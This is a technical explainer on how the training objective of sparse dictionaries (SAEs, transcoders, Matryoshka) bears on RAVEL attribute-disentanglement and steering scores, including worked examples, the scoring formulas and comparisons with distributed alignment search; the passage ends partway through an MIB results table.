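# How the training objective of a sparse dictionary affects its attribute-disentanglement and steering scores

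## Sparse dictionaries and their training objectives

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions for breaking down a language model's internal state. Ideally, each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as a country, a language or the sentiment of a sentence, and only a few directions are active on any given word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use these dictionaries to locate a piece of information inside a model and then change or remove it. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to reproduce the internal state it takes as input.

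A dictionary can also be trained to preserve the model's final output, to predict what a layer will compute, or to reconstruct the internal state several times using smaller and larger parts of the dictionary. Three benchmarks can help show whether these changes improve results. RAVEL measures whether an intervention changes one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, without changing its other attributes. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether deleting a few dictionary entries removes one concept without harming others. AxBench measures how well a direction steers generated text toward a concept. Scores on these tests also depend on choices other than the training objective, such as how many directions the dictionary has and how the experimenter picks among them.

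### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. The list has a fixed length, so one can treat it as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer L as a plain sum:

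h(L) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(L) + M(L)

Here h(0) is the initial vector for the token, and A and M are the outputs of the attention module and the MLP at each layer. This running total is the residual stream. Every later layer takes its input from it, so a change at one layer can affect everything downstream. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer of each of two models, one of them Google's Gemma-2-2B.

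### Why single neurons carry several concepts

The entries of an MLP activation are neurons, and researchers can record, silence or stimulate each one. Reading them one at a time would be the simplest way to interpret the activation, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells an observer very little.

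One proposed cause is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature registers as weak activity in its neighbours. Interference decreases as features become rarer and coincide less often.

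Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large models as an unproven hypothesis.

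The case against reading single entries is even stronger for the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, nothing in the architecture singles out its axes. Applying an invertible linear map such as a rotation to the whole space, then undoing it in the weights that follow, would change the entries but leave the model's behavior identical. A sparse dictionary is one attempt to find any meaningful directions without relying on the axes.

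### Encoder, latents and decoder directions

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x. In the basic design, which Karvonen and colleagues use as their reference point, the two steps are:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each index i is one latent. Its encoder weights wᵢ and bias aᵢ determine its activation fᵢ. The latent contributes fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction x̂, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. The vector b is the same for every input. The inputs that activate a latent need not correspond to the direction in which it moves the model when someone increases its activation.

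A long list of values generally cannot be recovered from a shorter vector, because many lists would fit, but recovery becomes feasible when the list is sparse. Older dictionary-learning methods search for the best sparse list separately for every input, which is too slow for the billions of activations from a language model. An SAE's encoder instead computes a sparse list in a single step. Bricken and colleagues give a second reason to prefer the encoder, even though it is cruder. A more elaborate search might extract features that the model itself cannot use, whereas the encoder closely resembles the model's own MLP layers.

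### The standard loss and a worked example

The standard loss adds two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Ideally, the penalty would count the active latents, but that count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the activation values as a workable substitute. However, the SAE could lower this penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every activation value and doubling the length of every decoder direction. SAEs therefore normally keep each decoder direction at length 1.

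In a small example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three latents, which stand for "France", "Japan" and "city". Each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, every aᵢ is −0.2, and b is zero. The activation is (0, 4) at the token "Paris" and (−4, 0) at "Tokyo".

| Latent | Decoder direction | Value on "Paris" | Value on "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 0 |
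| Japan | (−0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 2.2 |
| city | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 3.0 |

For "Paris", the France latent is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 3.0. The Japan latent is −3.4, which the encoder sets to zero. Neither entry of (0, 4) represents "France" or "city" on its own, but the latents separate the two attributes. The France and Japan latents point in opposite directions, like the pairs in the toy networks, which does no harm as long as no token needs both to be active.

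The reconstruction is 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2.2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.04, 3.72). Subtracting it from the true activation leaves (−0.04, 0.28), a squared error of 0.08. With λ = 0.4 the penalty is 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08, and the loss is 2.16. Raising the biases to zero would make the reconstruction of "Paris" perfect, but the activation values would then sum to 5.6 and the loss would rise to 2.24. The L1 penalty pushes activation values below those that give the best reconstruction, even when the right latents are active. Interpretability researchers call this shrinkage, and many newer sparsity rules are designed to avoid it.

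Three quantities from this example recur in every comparison of dictionaries.

**L0** is the average number of active latents per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. In the example, L0 is 2. Karvonen and colleagues report that earlier work found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200.

**Width** is the total number of latents, here 3. It includes dead latents, which never or almost never activate and, according to Barez and colleagues, can make up 10 to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

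**The reconstruction error term** is the difference x − x̂, here (−0.04, 0.28). Adding it to the reconstruction restores the original activation exactly. An experimenter who edits some latents can either add the error term, so that only the edits change the activation, or leave it out, so that the model runs on the edited reconstruction alone.

Width and L0 can vary independently. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small with the same sparsity penalty. As width increased from 768 to 98,304 latents, reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 changed only from 35 to 44.

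A lower loss does not guarantee a more useful dictionary. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents and needs two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent per combination has nine and needs only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the wider dictionary lowers the sparsity penalty from 2λ to about 1.41λ with no loss of accuracy. But it has no latent for "blue" that an experimenter could swap or delete. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. Researchers test disentanglement largely because the training loss does not reveal this kind of failure.

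### Objective, sparsity rule and selection

Published comparisons often vary several things at once, and three of them matter most here.

The *training objective*, the quantity whose error a dictionary learns to minimise, defines the four families compared here. A standard SAE reconstructs its input activation. An end-to-end dictionary is trained to preserve the model's final output when its reconstruction replaces the activation. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. A nested (Matryoshka) dictionary must reconstruct the activation from each of several prefixes of its list of latents, so the first latents have to reconstruct it without the rest.

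These targets define error differently. The standard objective penalizes all deviations of the same size equally, whether or not they matter to the rest of the model. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because a latent's effect on the model's output, which training never uses, can then serve as an independent check on what the latent means. End-to-end training makes that check less independent, but its target is closer to what the model does.

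The *sparsity rule* keeps the number of active latents low. Examples are the L1 penalty and TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Any sparsity rule can in principle be combined with any objective. Karvonen and colleagues sort improvements to SAEs into changes of network structure, activation function and loss function, which does not separate sparsity rules from objectives. Their "loss function" group includes both the nested SAE, which changes the target, and p-annealing, which changes only the penalty.

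Six of the seven designs they trained reconstruct the activation from all latents together and differ in how they enforce sparsity. The seventh combines the nested objective with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that shares a budget of active latents across a batch of tokens. Comparing it with the basic L1 design changes both the objective and the sparsity rule. Comparing it with plain BatchTopK, at equal width and similar L0, isolates the objective. Matching L0 matters because many of the benchmark's scores correlate strongly with it, and L0 cannot be set exactly in advance in designs that rely on a penalty.

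A dictionary's latents are unlabeled, so after training, an experimenter who wants to change the country of Paris must first decide which of perhaps 65,000 latents relate to countries. For their version of RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues made this selection with a binary mask, an on/off switch for each latent, trained on 7,000 examples. The original RAVEL study used a linear probe, a simple classifier, for the same step. For the concept-removal tests, Karvonen and colleagues instead chose a fixed number of latents, from 5 to 500. A mask trained on thousands of examples can select the many latents over which a dictionary has spread a concept, which is impossible with a limit of five. The score therefore depends on both the dictionary and the selection method, and an improvement from a better selection method can be mistaken for the effect of a better training objective.

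Two training runs will not yield the same dictionary, even with all three choices fixed. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents recur when only the random seed changes, although clear and frequent latents are more stable. They add that few comparisons between designs have rigorously accounted for this variation. A small gap in scores is therefore weak evidence of a difference between two objectives if each is represented by only one trained dictionary.

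### Two uses of a trained dictionary

Besides deleting latents, the tests use dictionaries in two main ways. One is to swap latent values between inputs, a form of interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies the values of selected latents from one input to the other, decodes the result, and inserts it into the model in place of the original activation. In the miniature example, copying the values of the France and Japan latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" changes the latents of "Paris" from (3.0, 0, 2.2) to (0, 2.2, 2.2). The decoded activation is (−3.08, −0.44), or (−3.12, −0.16) with the reconstruction error term added back. If the right latents are selected and the dictionary separates the attributes well, the model should now output Japan as the country of Paris and still output French as the language its people speak.

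Karvonen and colleagues usually add the error term back in their concept-removal tests, because omitting a large error could change the result by itself. They leave it out for RAVEL, after finding that including it often lowered the overall disentanglement score by about 0.02. A plausible reason is that the error term still carries information about the original entity. A gap of that size between two dictionaries is hard to interpret unless both evaluations treated the error term the same way.

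The other use is steering, which needs no second input. The experimenter adds a multiple of one decoder direction to the activation while the model generates text, then checks whether the text expresses the concept. Adding 5 times the France direction to the "Tokyo" activation (−4, 0) gives (−1, 4). On that vector the France latent is 2.4 and the Japan latent is zero, while the city latent stays at 3.0 because its direction is perpendicular to the France direction. A real dictionary has tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so adding one direction usually also moves the activation somewhat along the directions of other latents.

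## How the cause and isolate scores are computed

Testing a dictionary by copying latent values from one input to another requires deciding beforehand which answers should change and which should stay the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset that fixes those answers for thousands of entities, and defines the cause and isolate scores using it. Later evaluations of sparse dictionaries reuse the data and the scores, though not always in the same way.

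### The RAVEL dataset

RAVEL, short for "Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models", covers five types of entity. Each entity has a value for every attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | continent, country, language, timezone, latitude, longitude | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | gender, field, country of birth, year of birth, year of award | 928 | 100 |
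| Verb | past tense, singular form, pronunciation, definition | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | size, colour, texture, biological category | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | industry, duty, work location, gender bias | 799 | 50 |

The record for Seattle in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* lists North America, United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122 and the timezone America/Los_Angeles. Attribute prompts elicit one of these values from the model, for instance with the unfinished sentence "Seattle is a city in the country of". Entity prompts, which Huang and colleagues took from Wikipedia, mention an entity without eliciting a particular attribute, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

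The attributes depend on one another to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone makes its country easy to guess but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated, but the answer for both is a number.

Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways to test whether a method works on cases it has not seen. The *entity* split uses half the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The *context* split divides the templates instead and keeps the entities the same. The entity split is much harder for some attributes. When Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from the language model Llama2-7B, the classifiers identified the correct country for 78% of cities in the entity split and 100% in the context split. For the past tense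 of verbs, accuracy was 0% in the entity split and 100% in the context split. Nearly every verb has its own past tense, so a classifier has seen no training examples of the right answer for a new verb.

Before testing a method, the experimenter discards facts that the model cannot recall. Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities for Llama2-7B, and the model answered between 94% and 97% of prompts about them correctly, depending on the entity type. They accepted any latitude or longitude within two degrees of the correct value.

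### One test with Paris and Tokyo

Suppose an experimenter has selected latents meant to represent a city's country. The *base* prompt names the city whose country should change, and the *source* prompt names the city that supplies the new country.

1. The model reads the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter takes the activation at the last token of "Tokyo", encodes it with the dictionary and records the values of the selected latents.
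2. The model reads the base prompt "Paris is a city in the country of". The experimenter encodes the activation at the last token of "Paris". Llama2-7B splits the name into pieces, so this token is "is".
3. The experimenter overwrites the selected latents of "Paris" with the values from "Tokyo" and leaves all the others alone.
4. The decoder turns the edited list back into an activation, which replaces the original one, and the model completes the sentence. "Japan" counts as a success.
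5. The experimenter repeats the procedure with the same latents on base prompts about other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak" and "Paris is in the continent of". Here the right answers are still "French" and "Europe".

Muratore and Mathis (2026) write this rule as a gate in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The target is the source's value if the base prompt asks about the attribute under intervention, and the base's own value otherwise.

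The isolate test requires the model to keep placing Paris in Europe after its country is changed to Japan. A model that had consistently relocated Paris to Japan would answer "Asia", which the test counts as an error. The isolate score therefore measures whether the model stores a city's country and continent separately enough for someone to change one alone, rather than whether it reasons sensibly about the changed fact.

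### The formulas

Let x be a base prompt about entity E, x′ a source prompt about entity E′, and F the selected features of a model M. Huang and colleagues define the interchange intervention as

II(M, F, x, x′) = τ( M with F set to f′, run on x ), where f′ is the value of F when M runs on x′

and τ picks out the token the model predicts. For an attribute A, with A(E) standing for its correct value for entity E, the scores are:

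Cause(A) = share of pairs for which II(M, F, x, x′) = A(E′), where x asks about A

Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute A\*, of the share of pairs for which II(M, F, x\*, x′) = A\*(E), where x\* asks about A\*

Disentangle(A) = ½ [ Cause(A) + Iso(A) ]

The score for an entity type is the average of Disentangle(A) over its attributes, and the score for the whole dataset is the average over the five entity types. A city has six attributes, so the isolate score for "country" is an average over the other five. A country intervention that always changes the continent along with the country, but no other attribute, lowers the isolate score by 0.2 and the disentangle score by 0.1. An intervention that never changes the country lowers the disentangle score by 0.5.

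The formulas compare only final answers. According to Muratore and Mathis, investigators running interchange tests usually write a full algorithm to work out the expected answers, but the test uses only those answers, not the steps that produced them.

### Reading a score near 0.5

With just three attributes, a country intervention on Paris and Tokyo can turn out in several ways:

| What the intervention changes | Country | Continent | Language | Cause | Isolate | Disentangle |
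|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | France | Europe | French | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Everything | Japan | Asia | Japanese | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Country and continent | Japan | Asia | French | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Country only | Japan | Europe | French | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An intervention that does nothing therefore gets a disentangle score of about 0.5. This estimate follows from the formulas; Huang and colleagues do not report it. If the model already gets 3% of the prompts wrong, the isolate score is 0.97 and the disentangle score about 0.485. Pairs that share a value raise the score. If both cities are in Europe, the answer "Europe" counts towards the cause score for "continent" even though nothing has changed. With only six continents this could matter, unless the experimenter leaves such pairs out. The safest remedy is to measure the score of an empty intervention directly. *Evaluating Open-Source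 Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) does this and plots the result beside each method.

Huang and colleagues did measure the opposite extreme, replacing the whole activation at the entity's last token. This scored 40.5% on the entity split and 39.5% on the context split. A full replacement treats every attribute alike, so its average score is half the share of prompts on which the model gives either city's value, and would be 50% if the model always gave one or the other. A score of 40.5% implies that the model gave neither on at least 19% of prompts. The swap carried all the attributes across together and also disrupted some answers, perhaps because the activation also holds information about the sentence around the city.

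Only scores above about 0.5 therefore show an improvement over no intervention. A dictionary that scores 0.55 is 0.05 better than that baseline, and one that scores 0.45 is probably damaging the model's answers. Huang and colleagues' own SAE averaged 0.486 on the entity split, which is no better than leaving the model alone.

The average can also hide opposite failures. On unseen cities, the latents selected for "language" in that SAE had an isolate score of 91.8% and a cause score of 5.0%, for an average of 48.4%. Intervening on them usually preserved the other attributes but rarely changed the language. The latents for "country" had an isolate score of 40.4% and a cause score of 70.0%, for an average of 55.2%. Intervening on them usually changed the country but often changed other attributes too. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of selected features from about 1% to about 50%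 of the available dimensions, the cause score generally rose and the isolate score fell.

### Choosing the latents for an attribute

Huang and colleagues selected latents with a linear probe. They trained a classifier to predict the attribute's value from the latents, with an L1 penalty that drives most of the classifier's weights to zero, and kept the latents whose weights exceeded a threshold. They tried several penalty strengths and used the best one for each attribute.

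Chaudhary and Geiger trained a binary mask instead. It gives every latent a trainable number m and blends the base and source values:

f = (1 − σ(m/T)) · f(base) + σ(m/T) · f(source)

The sigmoid σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature that falls during training. With m = 0.5 and T = 1, σ is 0.62, so the latent takes 62% of its new value from Tokyo and 38% from Paris. At T = 0.0001, σ is practically 1 and the latent takes Tokyo's value. A latent with m = −0.5 keeps Paris's value at that temperature. Training adjusts every m so that the model's answers after the swap match the expected ones. Training a *multi-task* mask uses both examples in which the answer should change and examples in which it should not.

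The probe selects latents that carry information about the attribute, whether or not the model uses them, while the mask selects latents that produce the scored answers when swapped. The same dictionary can therefore receive two different scores. For example, a wide dictionary might have one latent for "France" and another for "French city", both active on "Paris". Either one is enough to predict the country, so the probe's L1 penalty tends to discard the other. That latent is then not swapped, and the model may still answer "France". A mask trained on the model's answers can learn to swap both.

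Huang and colleagues' results on single neurons show that the selection method alone can affect the score. They trained one mask on cause examples only and another on both cause and isolate examples. With the same model and neurons, the score on new templates was 49.8% for the first mask and 53.9% for the second. Their comparison between neurons and the SAE used a trained mask for the neurons but a probe for the SAE, so the SAE's lower score could come from its latents, the probe or both.

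Later papers do not always make clear which procedure they used to compute a score. *AdaptiveK* (2025) and *AbsTopK* (2025), which propose new dictionary designs, both describe finding the RAVEL latents with trained probes, but both present RAVEL alongside concept-removal tests from SAEBench, whose RAVEL test uses a mask. *AdaptiveK* reports a cause score of 0.6 for its design, roughly double that of other dictionaries at similar sparsity. That comparison is fair if every dictionary went through the same selection step, but the 0.6 cannot be compared with figures from Huang and colleagues. The names of the scores also vary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses "disentangle" for leaving the other attribute unchanged and "isolation" for the combined score, almost the reverse of the original usage.

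### SAEBench's version of the test

Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL to Gemma-2-2B and limited it to two entity types, testing country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. They had the model complete every prompt, then kept the 500 entities and 90 templates on which it was most accurate. They trained a multi-task mask for two passes through 7,000 examples. The swap should change the model's answer in half of these examples and leave it unchanged in the rest. They computed the score on a separate set of 3,000 examples. As in the original RAVEL, they made the swap only at the last token of the entity's name.

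| | Huang and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
| Entity types | 5 | 2 |
| Attributes | 23 | 6 |
| Selection of latents | L1 probe | multi-task mask |
| SAE width | 16,384 | about 4,000 to 65,000 |
| Best supervised score | 60.1% (new entities), 65.6% (new templates) | 0.87 |

The last row gives the score of a supervised method trained directly on the task, a multi-task form of distributed alignment search (DAS) that Karvonen and colleagues combined with a mask. The two scales differ enough that closely related methods score about 0.6 on one and 0.87 on the other.

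Part of the gap comes from the choice of attributes. Huang and colleagues report cause and isolate scores for each attribute, and averaging their supervised method's scores over only the six attributes that SAEBench kept raises its result on unseen entities from 60.1% to about 73%. Most of the increase comes from dropping the verbs, objects and occupations and the laureates' award and birth years. The cause scores for those two years were 4% and 2% on unseen laureates. A dictionary that scores 0.7 on SAEBench may therefore be no better at separating attributes than one that scored 0.55 in the original study.

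### What leaving out the error term does

Karvonen and colleagues omit the error term because adding it back lowered the cause score and often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. That drop is about 5% of the disentangle score's effective range, which runs from 0.5 to 0.87.

Including the error term matters more for a dictionary that reconstructs poorly. With the error term, an intervention that selects no latents restores the original activation exactly, so the average of the cause and isolate scores has a floor of about 0.5 for every dictionary. Without it, the model runs on the reconstruction alone. If the model still answers a share r of the prompts correctly, an empty intervention has an isolate score of r and a cause score near 0, so the floor drops to r/2.

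Chaudhary and Geiger's results on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, show how far the floor can drop. Their formulas include no error term, and they separately measured how often the model still gave a city's correct country and continent when it ran on the reconstruction. One open-source SAE of the basic L1 design, read at layer 1, preserved the right answer on 56% of the prompts in one test set and 47% in the other. Its disentangle scores were 43% and 45%. A TopK SAE from OpenAI preserved 95% in both sets and scored 73%. By the calculation above, an empty intervention on the L1 SAE would have scored only about 28% and 24%. Its latents therefore did separate the attributes to some extent, but a reader who expects a floor of 50% could not tell this from a score of 43%.

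RAVEL scores computed this way depend on both how well the latents separate attributes and how much of the relevant information the dictionary keeps. Sparser dictionaries usually keep less, so a comparison at unequal L0 can favour the denser one for this reason alone. Training objectives that sacrifice reconstruction for something else are also at a disadvantage. Neurons and DAS directions avoid this problem because a rotation of the activation loses no information. Adding the error term back would remove the disadvantage, but the error term would contain some information about Paris that the mask cannot change. For a dictionary with a large error, this might raise the isolate score more than it lowers the cause score. Publishing scores with and without the error term would show how much of a gap between two dictionaries is due to reconstruction.

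### Attribute pairs that resist separation

Huang and colleagues do not assume that every pair of attributes can be separated, and a perfect score may be out of reach for any method. Country and language are hard to separate, and so are latitude and longitude. A subspace that DAS found for one attribute in either pair also changed the answers about the other. All five supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, including a probe-based method, masks over neurons, and DAS with and without multi-task training. Since these methods are trained so differently, their shared trouble suggests that the difficulty lies in the model's activations rather than in any one way of searching them.

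Multi-task training helped with other overlaps. A DAS subspace for "continent" changed the timezone answer 62% of the time, which is unsurprising because most timezone names begin with a continent, as in "Europe/Moscow". Training DAS to leave the other attributes unchanged removed most of this effect. For "language", it raised the isolate score on new templates from 27.7% to 90.3%, but largely by changing the language less often. The cause score fell from 54.0% to 20.0%, the lowest of the six city attributes.

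Country and language may be hard to separate because the model stores the country at the city's token and computes the language from it in later layers. The token would then hold no separate language value to exchange, though language and continent can be separated. This explanation does not fit latitude and longitude, since neither can be computed from the other. The model may store a city's location as a single unit, or the two prompts may share whatever process produces a number. Huang and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

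Separability also depends on the layer. In Llama2-7B, the isolate score of the multi-task DAS subspace for "country" rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. In GPT-2 Small, Chaudhary and Geiger found that DAS could separate country from continent with about 95% accuracy in the first seven layers, after which its score declined as the information moved away from the city's token. The difficulty of the task therefore differs between dictionaries trained on different layers, even with the same model and prompts.

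SAEBench's three city attributes include country and language, one of the pairs that are hard to separate, so this difficulty affects every dictionary the benchmark scores. A new training objective can change which directions a dictionary learns, but it cannot separate two facts that the activation does not represent separately. The supervised score of 0.87 is therefore a more realistic upper limit for a dictionary than 1.

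## Distributed alignment search as the supervised reference

SAEBench's reference score of 0.87 comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses no dictionary. Given an attribute and the answers the model should give after a swap, DAS searches the activation for directions that produce those answers when swapped. A sparse dictionary learns its directions before anyone has chosen an attribute. The gap between a dictionary's score and the DAS score is a rough estimate of how much separation the dictionary loses because its training ignores the attributes.

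### How DAS finds a subspace

DAS looks for k directions in an activation of n entries. The directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Stacked as rows, they form a matrix W with k rows and n columns. To find a subspace for a city's country, training proceeds as follows:

1. W starts as k random orthonormal directions.
2. The model reads the source prompt about Tokyo, and the experimenter records the activation h′ at the last token of the city's name.
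3. The model reads the base prompt "Paris is a city in the country of". At the last token of the name, the experimenter replaces the activation h with h + Wᵀ(Wh′ − Wh).
4. The model completes the sentence. The loss is the cross-entropy on the counterfactual answer, −ln p("Japan"). It is 2.3 if the model gives "Japan" a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 if the probability is 0.9.
5. Gradient descent adjusts W to lower the loss, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure then repeats with other pairs of cities.

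In step 3, Wh contains the k coordinates of the Paris activation along the chosen directions. The formula replaces them with Tokyo's coordinates and leaves the component perpendicular to those directions unchanged.

The earlier example of two-entry activations, (0, 4) for "Paris" and (−4, 0) for "Tokyo", shows this with k = 1. If the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate of "Paris" is 3.2 and that of "Tokyo" is −2.4. The swap moves "Paris" by −5.6 along the direction, to (−3.36, −0.48). Its coordinate along the perpendicular "city" direction is 2.4 before and after. One direction replaces both the France and Japan latents, and there is no reconstruction error to add back or leave out.

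A binary mask on neurons is a restricted version of DAS in which every direction must be one of the activation's axes. Comparing the two therefore shows how much it helps to allow other directions.

### The multi-task version

The basic loss rewards only changing the target attribute, so a subspace that carries the whole identity of Tokyo satisfies it perfectly. Huang and colleagues added a term for each of the other attributes. With m attributes in total, the multi-task loss for attribute A is

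L(A) = L_cause(A) + (1 / (m − 1)) · Σ L_iso(A\*), summed over every other attribute A\*

Here L_cause is the loss from step 4. L_iso is the cross-entropy on the base city's own answer when the same swap is applied to a question about another attribute. For "country", the L_cause term pushes the model towards "Japan", and the average of five L_iso terms pushes it to keep answering "French", "Europe" and so on. The cause and isolate parts have equal weight, as in the disentangle score, so multi-task DAS comes close to optimising what the benchmark measures.

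For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained multi-task DAS jointly with a binary mask. DAS learns new axes for the activation and the mask selects which of them to swap, so k doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Their score of 0.87 therefore comes from supervising both the axes and the mask, whereas a dictionary's score comes from supervising only the mask.

### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared eight interventions on Llama2-7B. The table gives the average disentangle score, in percent, over the five entity types.

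| Intervention | Labels used in training | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | none | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | none | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear adversarial probe | attribute values | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask on neurons | answers that should change | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask on neurons | answers that should and should not change | 53.7 | 53.9 |
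| DAS | answers that should change | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | answers that should and should not change | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The adversarial probe finds a subspace whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. For the principal components and the SAE, "none" describes only how the directions were learned, because a probe trained on attribute values then selected among those directions.

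With the same labels, DAS scored 4.3 points higher than a neuron mask on new entities and 7.5 points higher on new templates. Adding the isolate examples raised the DAS scores by another 3.6 and 8.3 points, and the neuron mask scores by 1.5 and 4.1. The SAE scored 11.5 and 18.8 points lower than multi-task DAS, but part of that gap may come from selecting the SAE's latents with a probe. Each score comes from a single test run, so the table doesn't show how much the scores vary by chance.

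For cities, the gain came entirely from the isolate score. On unseen cities, plain DAS had a cause score of 73.0% and an isolate score of 51.3%, while the multi-task version had 57.1% and 89.8%. The multi-task version changed the target attribute less often but left the other attributes unchanged far more often.

For verbs, this trade-off brings no benefit. On unseen verbs, plain DAS changed the past tense 92.0% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 11.9% of the time. The multi-task version preserved them 88.4% of the time but changed the past tense only 1.2% of the time. Its average score over all verb attributes was 49.5%, about what an intervention that does nothing would score. The past tense of a new verb never occurs in the training data, so perhaps only directions that carry the verb's whole identity transfer to new verbs.

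### Subspace size and layer

A larger k tends to raise the cause score and lower the isolate score, just as selecting more latents does. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of Llama2-7B's 4,096 dimensions and chose the size with the best disentangle score on separate tuning data, which was 512 or 2,048 for most attributes. Multi-task DAS still reached high scores with only about 4% of the dimensions, because its loss penalises directions that also carry other attributes. The multi-task neuron mask also generally worked better without an explicit penalty on its size.

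DAS scores also depend on the layer. In early layers, the subspaces that multi-task DAS found for "country" did not transfer to unseen cities, which kept the cause score low. The cause score was relatively high from layer 8 onwards, but the two scores were not best balanced until layer 16, when the isolate score had caught up. A fair reference for a dictionary is therefore a DAS subspace from the same layer.

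### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Llama2-7B study left open whether the SAE would have done better with a well-chosen mask. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), trained a binary mask on both neurons and SAE latents, so the selection method no longer differed between them. It used two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 2B and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1 8B, and also tested the smaller Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small without SAEs.

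The relevant half of the benchmark measures how well a method finds a particular variable inside a model. The tasks are multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, two-digit addition, working out which of two named people receives an object (on GPT-2 Small), and RAVEL's questions about the continent, country and language of cities. Each task has a small hand-written algorithm with named variables, such as the position of the correct answer among four choices. For most tasks, the score is the share of swaps after which the language model's output matches the algorithm's.

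On RAVEL, half the base prompts are about the attribute under intervention and half are about another attribute. This score is therefore close to the average of the cause and isolate scores, and an empty intervention should get about 50%. The labels also cover both kinds of prompt, so DAS in this benchmark resembles the multi-task version. Its RAVEL subspaces have an eighth as many dimensions as the residual stream.

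The table gives the RAVEL results in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Attribute and model | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
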